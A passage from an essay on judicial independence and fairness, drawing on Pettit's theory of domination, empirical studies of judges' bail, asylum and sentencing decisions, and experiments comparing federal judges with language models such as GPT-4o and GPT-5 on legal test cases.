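With q at 1 percent, C's accuracy is 89.6 percent, slightly lower than A's. Whenever q is below 2.5 percent, C is more accurate than an incorruptible judge who is right 89 percent of the time. If the minister is so scrupulous that q is practically zero, there is almost no case against C on grounds of accuracy.

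### By the ministry's leave

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that something is wrong in situations like this even if the call never comes. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit, 2002) defines domination as subjection to another's arbitrary power of interference, whether or not the other person ever uses it. A power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects. The idea comes from Roman law and from later republican writers, who liked the example of a slave who may do as he pleases all day, but only because his kindly master lets him. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, held that a man was a slave even if he served "the best and gentlest man in the world".

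Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern example of an employer who has the power to fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets the employee speak freely at election time. The employee has latitude but still speaks by permission. The 500 citizens who beat the state in Judge C's court are in much the same position. Each won with the ministry's permission, because the ministry could have taken any of those rulings away. People also rely on courts to protect their other freedoms, so a ministry that controls the judge has some control over any right a citizen would need the court to enforce.

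A future government might sack the judges and replace Judge A with a loyalist, but this differs from the situation in C's court, where the power to interfere already exists. Pettit distinguishes between it being possible *for* an agent to interfere and it being possible *that* some agent will acquire the power to do so. Citizens in A's court face only the second possibility. Citizens in both courts have reason to worry in proportion to the risk, but those in C's court also have a complaint about the power itself, which doesn't shrink as the risk does.

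In the 2002 article, Pettit ranks domination without interference as worse for freedom than interference without domination. His model of the second is a fair system of law that people have to obey. A citizen who rightly loses before A has to pay a tax or give up a claim, but under rules that no official can bend. On Pettit's ranking, that citizen is freer than one who wins before C and keeps the money, though the winner may well be better off in other ways.

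On Pettit's account, an agent that doesn't know it could interfere has no power of interference in the full sense, and so doesn't dominate. If the ministry doesn't know that C would obey, its citizens face only the possibility of domination. C still fails the counterfactual test, because a call from the ministry would change the ruling. Lack of independence is therefore not quite the same as domination.

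Other philosophers disagree with Pettit about where the wrong lies. As Pettit reports his view, Kolodny objects to people standing in relations of inferiority to one another, and an unused power isn't enough to create such a relation. The stronger party must exercise or welcome the power, or the weaker must submit to it, for example by feeling afraid. On that view, an official who regretted having influence over C and never used it might not be wronging anyone. Goldwater argues that supposed cases of domination without interference do involve interference. If that is right, we can object to C's arrangement without giving up the ordinary idea that freedom means the absence of interference.

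Simpson objects that Pettit's reasoning implies nobody could ever be free. He imagines three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, though they have no plan to cooperate. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because his safety depends on their good will. But everyone who lives among other people is exposed to some group that could overpower them, so everyone would be dominated too. By the same reasoning, no judge could be independent, since the police, the army and the ministry could together coerce anyone, including A.

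Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anybody, and Pettit repeats this main point in the 2026 paper. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back up an insult, but not if they would support one another without knowing it. The reply works well enough for the two judges, because the ministry already exists and can make a telephone call, whereas the conspiracy against A has not yet formed. It is less convincing for a group whose members could quickly discover that they would support one another.

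### The judge with a coin

A judge can be free from outside control and still be unfair. A judge who decides cases by tossing a coin passes the counterfactual test perfectly, because nobody's wishes affect the result. Neither party has an advantage either. But the result doesn't depend on the merits, so over 1,000 cases like those above, the judge would wrongly decide against citizens about 250 times and against the state about 250 times.

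Independence of judgement arguably also requires a judge to decide on the merits as he sees them, which someone who flips a coin does not do. The counterfactual test covers only the part of independence that concerns control. But a judge who also meets this other requirement can still be unfair. Suppose a judge listens carefully to everyone but sincerely believes that witnesses who sweat are lying, and decides accordingly. If sweating is about equally common on both sides, his errors favour neither side. He decides on the merits as he sees them, but a party can lose because its honest witness was nervous.

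Ferejohn and Kramer argue that protecting judges from politicians removes some pressure to ignore the law, but "it also frees them from any pressure to follow it". Judges have friends, investments and ideologies, and somebody has to correct the ones who give in to them. Judges also have to choose among respectable legal methods that lead to different results. Ferejohn and Kramer want judges to be accountable as well as independent because they think voters have some claim to influence these choices.

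### Judging one's own cause

Lawyers express the principle that saved Tumey in a Latin maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be judge in their own cause". If the maxim had no exceptions, impartiality would be a necessary condition for fair adjudication. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth.

Sometimes no disinterested judge is available. When American courts argued in the early nineteenth century about how far federal jurisdiction reached, the federal courts had an interest in extending it and the state courts in limiting it, so whichever had the last word would be ruling on its own power. Sometimes a disinterested judge is too expensive, as in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, where players call the balls on their own side of the net. Sometimes the people who know most about a subject also have an interest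 in it. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke objected that a college of physicians was acting as both judge and party when it punished people for practising without a licence. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then decide their cases, partly because a ban on combining these functions would have disrupted too many agencies.

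The hardest cases for the maxim are about judges' own pay. The US Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's salary while the judge is in office. In *United States v. Will* (1980) and *United States v. Hatter* (2001), federal judges sued the government for breaking that rule. Any federal judge who heard the claims stood to gain if they succeeded. The Supreme Court decided them anyway under the "rule of necessity". *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that under this principle, if every judge has the same disqualifying interest, none has to step aside. In both cases the judges won part of what they asked for.

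Vermeule doubts that the rule is as necessary as its name suggests. Courts decline other cases for prudential reasons, and they could have declined these claims too, leaving the judges to seek help from Congress. He thinks the only plausible defence is that these lawsuits protect the judiciary from political retaliation. Alexander Hamilton had made the underlying point about legislators' salaries in 1787: "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." On this defence, the legal system accepts judges who are not impartial in a few cases about pay so that judges can be independent in all the others.

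These examples don't show that a judge can be fair without being impartial. Vermeule is writing about how to design institutions, and he shows that a legal system may be right to let an interested judge decide. It doesn't follow that the decision is fair to the other side. A hospital may be right to let an exhausted surgeon operate when nobody else is available, but the surgeon's exhaustion still puts the patient at greater risk. The government's lawyers in *Will* could complain that they had lost part of their case to judges with money at stake. Since every other judge had the same interest, the arrangement might be excusable, but that wouldn't answer the complaint.

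Vermeule quotes a passage from Hobbes's *Leviathan* that gives two reasons for the maxim. The first is about accuracy. People presumably act for their own benefit, so nobody is a fit arbitrator in their own cause. The second would apply even to a perfectly fit arbitrator. Fairness allows each party an equal benefit, so if one party may be the judge, the other may too. No amount of testing could answer this argument. It lets the worker object even to the employer's very accurate system, because the worker didn't get to supply one. The tennis players have less to complain about because each has the same privilege on their own side of the net.

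The salary cases concern impartiality. To test whether independence of judgement is necessary, we can return to one of the 450 citizens who deserved to win before Judge C and did. The ministry was silent, C weighed the evidence carefully, and the ruling was right. It seems odd to call that ruling unfair, but the citizen was suing the state in a court that the state could have controlled at any time, and would have good reason to ask for another judge in the next case. Independence is therefore hard to defend as a condition of every fair ruling, but much easier to defend as a condition of facing an opponent on fair terms.

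### How independent is independent enough?

The formula given earlier makes independence all-or-nothing, because a judge fails if even one wish would change the result in one case. Probably no human judge would pass, since most people would change a ruling on a parking fine to save their child from a kidnapper.

A more useful measure is the share of decisions that a particular outsider could change. If the ministry always wanted the state to win, it could reverse 500 of C's 1,000 decisions. Suppose another judge also decided 1,000 cases but would obey the ministry only in tax cases, and citizens won 40 of those. The ministry could then reverse 4 percent of that judge's decisions. This is an improvement overall, but taxpayers in that court are as exposed to the ministry as anyone in C's. Pettit similarly treats domination as depending on how easily someone can interfere, how arbitrary the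 power is and how many choices it covers.

Pettit also holds that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This "eyeball test" does not require complete insulation, and social norms can provide some of the protection that law does not. A citizen might pass the test before a judge whom only a kidnapper could sway, but not before one whom the opposing party could sway with a phone call.

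Federal judges in the United States can be independent of politicians' wishes about a single case without being independent of the general political mood. According to Ferejohn and Kramer, Congress can seldom punish a judge for a particular ruling because its powers over budgets and jurisdiction are blunt, so it tends to react to accumulated grievances. Judges have responded by developing doctrines that keep them out of political trouble. No politician dictates the result of any one case, but the results over many cases differ from what they would be if Congress lacked these powers. Appointments have a slower effect. Vermeule cites research suggesting that the Supreme Court follows election results after a delay, because elected politicians choose the justices.

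Vermeule recommends adding precautions against self-dealing only until the next one would do more harm than good, and he admits that designers have to guess where that point lies. Guarantees of independence should be weighed the same way, because a rule that makes it harder to remove an honest judge for an unpopular ruling also makes it harder to remove a lazy or corrupt one.

### Is independence only a means to accuracy?

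According to *Methods of judicial selection & their impact on judicial independence*, the common view in the legal community is that independence has no value in itself. Burbank shares this view, as do Ferejohn and Kramer. Kornhauser (2002), in *Is Judicial Independence a Useful Concept?*, goes further and argues that the concept is not useful, partly because people can't agree on what it means. He thinks researchers would do better to study directly how particular institutions affect judges' performance. If performance means accuracy, the only thing wrong with Judge C is the 0.4q.

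But independence can serve an aim other than accuracy. For Ferejohn and Kramer, that aim is a process in which judges decide for reasons that the legal culture accepts. Suppose the law allows any sentence between two and four years for an offence, and a judge who would have chosen two years imposes four after a call from the ministry. Both sentences are consistent with the law and the facts, so the call doesn't make the judge less accurate, but the defendant will serve two extra years because a minister wanted it. A defender of accuracy could say that the law also requires the judge to choose the sentence for proper reasons, but that would make independence part of the definition of accuracy.

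Independence also lets people rely on the law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) that there is no point in guiding one's conduct by the law if the courts will decide disputes for other reasons. This is partly an argument about accuracy, since Raz wanted courts to apply the law correctly. But people make plans before they see any rulings. A builder who knows about Judge C can't rely on her contract with the state, because she has to guess whether the ministry will interfere when the bill is due. She may turn the work down even if the ministry would have kept quiet and C would have ruled correctly. Ferejohn and Kramer describe the benefit of independent courts as a capacity to commit, since a government that can't interfere can make promises that people believe.

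These arguments are weakest if C's readiness to obey is a complete secret, even from the ministry. Then nobody changes their plans because of it and, by Pettit's condition, nobody dominates anyone. If the ministry also never calls, no sentence is longer than it would have been. The only remaining problem is the risk that the ministry will one day call without knowing whether C would obey. In this case, the lawyers who treat independence as a means to accuracy seem to be right, but only until an official learns that C would obey.

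## Who applies the law more accurately, human judges or AI?

The 97 percent for the employer's system and the 90 percent for Judges A, B and C are invented. Real figures are scarce because nobody has a list of the right answers to a year's worth of lawsuits. Researchers have instead looked for decisions that later events can prove wrong, compared judges who hear similar cases, and written test cases for judges to decide. They have also given some of those test cases to language models.

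### Bail in New York

Of all judicial decisions, bail decisions come closest to having right answers that can be checked. When a New York judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, the law allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court, and whether a released defendant returns can be observed. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their program used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear. It combined many decision trees, with each new tree concentrating on correcting the errors of the trees before it, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of such research.

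Comparing the program with the judges is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. But New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The program can start with the lenient judges' 90 and choose the 10 it rates as riskiest to jail. The lenient judges released the other 80, so researchers know how many of them missed court and can check whether that is fewer than among the 80 released by strict judges.

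The program chose better than the judges in a simulation covering all of them. It cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed court dates. The simulation had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and more than half of these released defendants failed to appear.

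Judges also know things that aren't in the record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the two predictions as

machine: f(X), judge: g(X, U, ε),

where X is the recorded information, U is relevant information that only the judge has, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, and ε is the influence of tiredness and other distractions. U should make the judge more accurate than the machine and ε less. To see which matters more, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program to imitate the judges' own decisions from X alone. The imitation did better than the judges, so whatever they added to the record seems to have been mostly noise.

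The judges may have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, note that many New York judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, which the bail statute leaves out. The economist Ashesh Rambachan designed a test that allows for some differences of aim in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). A judge can have private information and any view of how bad a missed court date is compared with a needless night in jail, as long as he applies that view consistently. Suppose that 40 percent of the younger defendants a judge releases miss court, while at most 30 percent of the older defendants he jails would have done so. Unless he minds a missed date less when the defendant is young, he has misjudged some defendants' risk. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic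 mistakes like this. The test catches only the clearest mistakes, so the other judges may have made some too.

Bail, unlike most adjudication, requires predicting the future. The Nevada referee has to decide what a worker did last March, and no later event will show whether the referee was right. The New York results also come from simulations in which the program decides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects when real programs only advised judges.

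### Asylum claims and lunch breaks

*Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, reports that two asylum judges in the same Miami courthouse had admission rates of 5 and 88 percent for Colombian applicants. If the two judges saw the same mix of cases, they must have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100. If each case also had one right answer, one of them was wrong every time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 41.5 percent. This pair is extreme, and most of their colleagues had rates that were closer together.

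That 83 is a minimum, and it holds only if the stricter judge refuses everyone the lenient judge refuses. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case. In up to half of their disagreements, the judge with the more lenient record wanted the tougher result. This can happen if, for example, a judge is hard on drug offences but easy on white-collar crime. Comparing judges' overall rates therefore misses some of the noise.

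The order of cases also affects decisions. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they had granted it to the previous applicant. One strong claim doesn't make the next less likely to be strong, but the judges seem to expect it to, like roulette players who think red is due after a run of black. The effect is small, but it can't be justified as a use of discretion.

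A more famous finding, that hungry judges are harsher, deserves less confidence. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on parole boards. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65 percent, fell almost to zero before each meal break, and returned to about 65 percent afterwards. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) learned from the people who ran the hearings that the boards did not hear cases in random order. They tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed much less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for lawyers. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that part of the pattern could arise without hunger. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a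 long case just before a break will end the session with a run of refusals. Food may still have some effect, but this study can't show how much.

### One war-crimes appeal, three kinds of judge

These studies show that judges are inconsistent, but they don't compare judges with a machine on a question of law. To make that comparison, researchers need a case that both can decide, including everything a judge would read.

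In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to read the file and decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had to decide whether to affirm the conviction of a general who had supported forces that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether a person aids a crime only if the help is "specifically directed" towards it.

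The file came in four versions, which paired one of two precedents with one of two defendants. Some judges received an earlier decision in which the tribunal held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming, and others received one in which it held that specific direction was necessary, which supported reversing. One defendant, Ante Horvat, regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. The other, Borislav Vuković, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters considered this difference legally irrelevant, because a defendant's conduct after the war doesn't change whom he helped during it.

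In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the same task to 91 students at elite US law schools. Posner and Saran then gave each version of the task 25 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the rate at which each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
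|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they affirmed Vuković's conviction 93 percent of the time and Horvat's only 56 percent. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. By contrast, the students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant.

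The judges were twice as likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him, which no theory explains. With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few odd decisions could produce this. But precedent also had a barely detectable effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), in which 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it strictly follows the legal rule even when the result seems unjust. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-4o still affirmed about three times in four when the precedent supported reversing. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards affirming because most real appeals fail. If we count a decision as right when it matches the precedent, and weight the four versions equally, GPT-4o scores 61 percent, the students about 66 and the judges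 about 42. However, the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who rejected it broke no rule. GPT-4o was also somewhat inconsistent, as 24 of its 100 decisions changed when Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings.

Newer models followed the precedent more closely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the human judges by about 60 percentage points on average, which is possible only if it nearly always reversed when the precedent supported reversing. It showed no sympathy effect, but other models did. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was easier on the sympathetic defendant, and in one setting Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathy cues because it could read only summaries of the longest documents. This is puzzling because, by their own account, the cues appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received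 word for word.

They also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it sometimes mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who lets moral and practical consequences influence the ruling, it affirmed his conviction every time and explained why the rule was good policy.

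### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Few federal judges ever see a war-crimes appeal, and they might do better with a more familiar kind of case. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about an ordinary road accident. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. Her pain and other non-financial losses come to $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

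Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived, and made sure the accident never happened there. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, but this made no detectable difference.

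In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. This table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions.

| Court | Place of accident | Home of both parties | Correct law | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
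| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges were right in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 percent, and GPT-5 was right in all 200. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's opinions and found them clear and accurate. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Older models ranged from 92 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50 percent for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1.

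GPT-5 had probably not memorised the answers. When Posner and Saran asked where the materials came from, it failed to identify the source and more than once confidently attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult and much less time than usual, so they would probably do better than 52 percent in court.

The 200 correct answers are less impressive than 200 correct judges would be because, as Posner and Saran accept, running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question many times. GPT-4.1, for example, applied the law of the parties' home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. If Wyoming's courts all used GPT-4.1, they would get every case like Parker's wrong, whereas 10 of the 13 human judges who had to apply Wyoming's rule got it right.

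### Is every departure from the rule an error?

In their answer key, Klerman and Spamann treat South Dakota's standard as if it had one right answer. Posner and Saran doubt this. Under the standard, judges consider where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred, and the materials even allowed judges to give some weight to which state has the better law. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident may therefore have used the discretion the standard gives.

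The judges' written reasons help show how many of the departures this defence can cover. Of the 26 judges who departed from the answer key in South Dakota, 14 made the same mistake of looking at the home Rodgers moved to after the accident, although the standard concerns where he lived at the time. If we accept the other 12 decisions as legitimate, the judges' overall score rises from 52 to 72 percent, and even that may be generous. Posner and Saran quote one opinion as an example of reasonable discretion, but in it the judge speculates that Rodgers lived in Nebraska only because he had been in prison there. According to the file, both friends had lived in Nebraska all their lives, and Posner and Saran themselves list the remark as a factual error in their appendix.

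Judges reached the correct answer in 23 of 33 cases where the law gave Parker full compensation, but in only 9 of 28 where it limited her to $250,000. Some may have disliked the result that the law required, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Of the 48 judges in South Dakota, 33 chose the law without the cap and only 26 chose the law of the place of the accident, although Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising the study for other lawyers, stress a tendency to choose the latter.

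If the judges were avoiding the cap, their accuracy depends on what we think law is. On a formalist view, they were wrong about half the time. On the view that a badly injured person should always receive full compensation, 42 of the 61 judges (69 percent) were right, and GPT-5 was right only half the time. Hardly anyone holds such an extreme view, because it would make the choice-of-law rules pointless, but applying it to the same decisions reverses the ranking of the judges and GPT-5. Anyone measuring accuracy therefore has to decide how far the law lets a judge avoid an unjust result.

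In both studies, Posner and Saran are reluctant to call the AI the better judge. In *Judge AI*, they point out that GPT-4o decided like the students. "Unless we think that students are better judges than professionals", they write, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals too. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* *Judge AI* also argues that departing from a rule to avoid a bad outcome is one of human judges' strengths and may help to keep the public's confidence.

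GPT-4o's resemblance to the students in one respect is weak evidence that the shared trait is a fault. Professional judges are better than students at many parts of the job, such as running a trial or spotting a weak witness, but they may not be better at applying an unfamiliar precedent in under an hour. Experience may also have taught them to trust their first reaction to a defendant.

We can better assess the defence of human discretion by asking whether the judge could have openly defended each departure from the law, which was Ferejohn and Kramer's test for improper influence. A judge could say in public that a cap on damages is unjust. The two judges in Wyoming who wrongly refused to apply Kansas law did roughly that, by claiming an exception for public policy. But no judge wrote that Horvat should go free because he was sorry. A judge might have treated his remorse as evidence that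 he never meant to help the killers, but nobody gave that reason either. So legal realism gives the judges a fair defence in the accident case, but a poor one in the war-crimes appeal.

Much of the judges' behaviour fits neither law nor sympathy. Holste and Spamann (2025) warn in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that such unexplained variation could come from legal or non-legal influences. The judges may have been responding to legal considerations that the experimenters did not vary, or to nothing in particular.

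A developer could try to build an AI that makes the same exceptions as human judges. Posner and Saran doubt that this would work, because models learn from opinions and textbooks, which describe judges as following the law. If judges' published reasons leave out what influenced their decisions, a model can't learn it from them. A model that did copy judges completely would also have to decide on grounds that it left out of its opinions, which Posner and Saran think a democracy would find hard to accept.

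### Can a model's answer show what a law means?

Some judges want to use language models to find out what words in legal texts mean. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under the installer's insurance policy. He suggested that judges might ask models like ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of such words, since these models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing. The idea appeals to textualists, who think judges should read a law as a reasonable person would have understood its words when the legislature passed it.

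Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that there is nothing to check an AI's answer against. A standard example is the sign "no vehicles in the park". Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked ChatGPT to estimate how many people would call a bicycle, an ambulance and other objects vehicles. They tried several prompts and chose one whose answers resembled an earlier survey of real people. Pruss and Allen say that this only recreates the survey. Textualists themselves describe ordinary meaning as what a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand. Such a reader cannot be surveyed, and deciding what counts as reasonable requires a value judgement.

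The person asking also has to choose how much context to include. In a later case, a robber's sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, and they consistently defined it as requiring tangible force. He might have got a different answer if he had described the robbery and asked whether the gunman had restrained the cashier. Judges would become more consistent if they all agreed on one model and one way of asking, but Pruss and Allen argue that this would only move the subjective choices from judges to the companies that build the models.

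Other research also suggests that models' answers depend on how a question is worded. Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) found that models' answers to constitutional questions changed with the prompt and with the counterarguments they received. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on 138 insurance scenarios and found that their answers were unstable when the questions were systematically varied. It adds that even a perfectly stable model would be a poor guide if it were wrong a fifth of the time and gave no reliable sign of when.

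Pruss and Allen's objection matters when the parties disagree about what the law itself means, but not every legal question involves such a disagreement. The meaning of "the place where the accident happened" is clear when both cars were in Kansas, so GPT-5's results in Wyoming are evidence that it can apply a clear rule. When the meaning is disputed, human judges have the same difficulty, as Pruss and Allen acknowledge. They think textualist judges already present value judgements as facts about language, and that using a model would make this harder to notice.

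### Cases that the tests leave out

In both experiments, the facts were already settled. The parties had agreed on them in the war-crimes appeal, and an earlier judge had written them down in the accident case, so GPT-5 never had to decide whether Rodgers was the driver. In the Nevada appeal, by contrast, the employer might say that the worker ignored a warning, and the worker might say that nobody gave one.

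Human judges may not be good at assessing disputed testimony. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A judge who hears a witness questioned for an hour and can compare the testimony with documents may do better. But no experiment like *Silicon Formalism* has compared human and AI judges on disputed testimony, so nobody knows which would find the facts more accurately.

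The test files also contained every relevant document and a competent argument from both sides. In real cases, a worker without a lawyer may leave out the best point or send the wrong form, and someone then has to notice what is missing. The models also did not have to write more than a paragraph of reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a harder task, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual answers were correct 72 percent of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was correct less than 40 percent of the time. Members of the examining committee said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models that did best on the American tests might also have done better on this exam, but those tests required only a short ruling on one question, not a full judgment.

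Accuracy is hardest to test on new legal questions, because there is no answer key until a court has answered them. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where people agree that a rule should apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the results. They add that such agreement can break down, and it did in the accident case. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, when Kansas still had its cap on damages. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to have a jury decide how much an injury is worth. A model with a perfect score on the experiment would have applied the cap whenever the rules pointed to Kansas, and its score would not have shown whether it could recognise a good argument that the cap was unconstitutional.

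## Who can be kept independent, human judges or AI?

GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case doesn't show whether OpenAI, or a court that bought the model, could have made it rule the other way. Human judges' records usually don't show whether pressure could have changed their rulings either. The ministry never called Judge C, for example, so that judge's record doesn't show what a call would have done. Elections help because researchers know when the pressure on a judge rises and can check whether the rulings change.

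### Sentencing before an election

Most American states make their trial judges face the voters periodically. In Pennsylvania, a sitting judge faces only a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 convictions there for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. After allowing for the sentencing guidelines and other features of each case, they found that judges about to face the voters gave sentences at least three months longer than judges who had just won a term. The median sentence was 12 months. They estimate that elections added between 1,818 and 2,705 years of prison time in these cases.

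Their explanation is that voters know almost nothing about judges, so a judge can lose the job over one publicised case. A lenient sentence makes news when the offender commits another crime, but an overly harsh one rarely does. It is therefore safer for any judge to be harsher, and even the harshest judges in the data became more so. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also use Pennsylvania data, but they describe strict judges becoming more lenient before an election if they have a reputation for strictness, and lenient judges becoming stricter. On either account, a defendant's sentence depends partly on the judge's election date, which no lawyer could cite in court as a reason for it.

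*Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) found that judges in Washington State, who face election every four years, gave sentences for serious crimes that were about 10 percent longer at the end of their terms than at the beginning. Judges also became 50 percent more likely to exceed the range in the sentencing guidelines, which accounts for much of the increase. Sentences did not follow this cycle when the judge was about to retire or the crime was minor.

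North Carolina's judges move to a new district every six months, so their sentences come closest to showing what a judge would have done under different pressure. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023) reports that felony sentences rose as an election approached only when judges had an opponent and were sitting in the district that would vote on them. The judges' sentences in other districts didn't vary significantly with the electoral calendar.

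These states may not be typical. In *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, Dippel and Poyker (2019) collected data from ten states. They confirmed the effect in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but found very little evidence of it in the other six that elect their judges. The effect was generally stronger where judges faced more competition.

### How tenure, pay, random assignment and appeal protect judges

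Secure tenure removes the threat of dismissal. In England, the Act of Settlement of 1701 provided that judges would hold office during good behaviour and could be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament.

American immigration judges are much easier to remove. In *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government data, counts 279 who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38 percent of the judges in post beforehand. TRAC also followed 130 judges who stayed on the bench from fiscal year 2021 through 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share of asylum claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

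Fear of dismissal may explain part of that increase, but the law and the cases changed too. *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026) lists an asylum ban and new legal manoeuvres alongside the mass firings. The share of successful claims had also been falling already under the previous president. The power to dismiss can also change results by letting a government replace judges, even if none of them is afraid. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had been serving before President Trump took office.

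Rules about pay have a similar purpose. In 1346, English judges had to swear that they would take no gifts from the parties. Today the worry is more often about the government that pays them. Paulic, a journalist, reports that the EU's Court of Justice lets a state depart from its usual rules on judges' pay for a reason such as an excessive deficit, but that in principle the measure should not single out judges.

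Random assignment limits what anyone gains by controlling one judge. If a ministry has one friendly judge in a court of ten, it can expect a tenth of its cases to reach that judge. The losing party can then appeal to other judges, who can compare the result with the published reasons.

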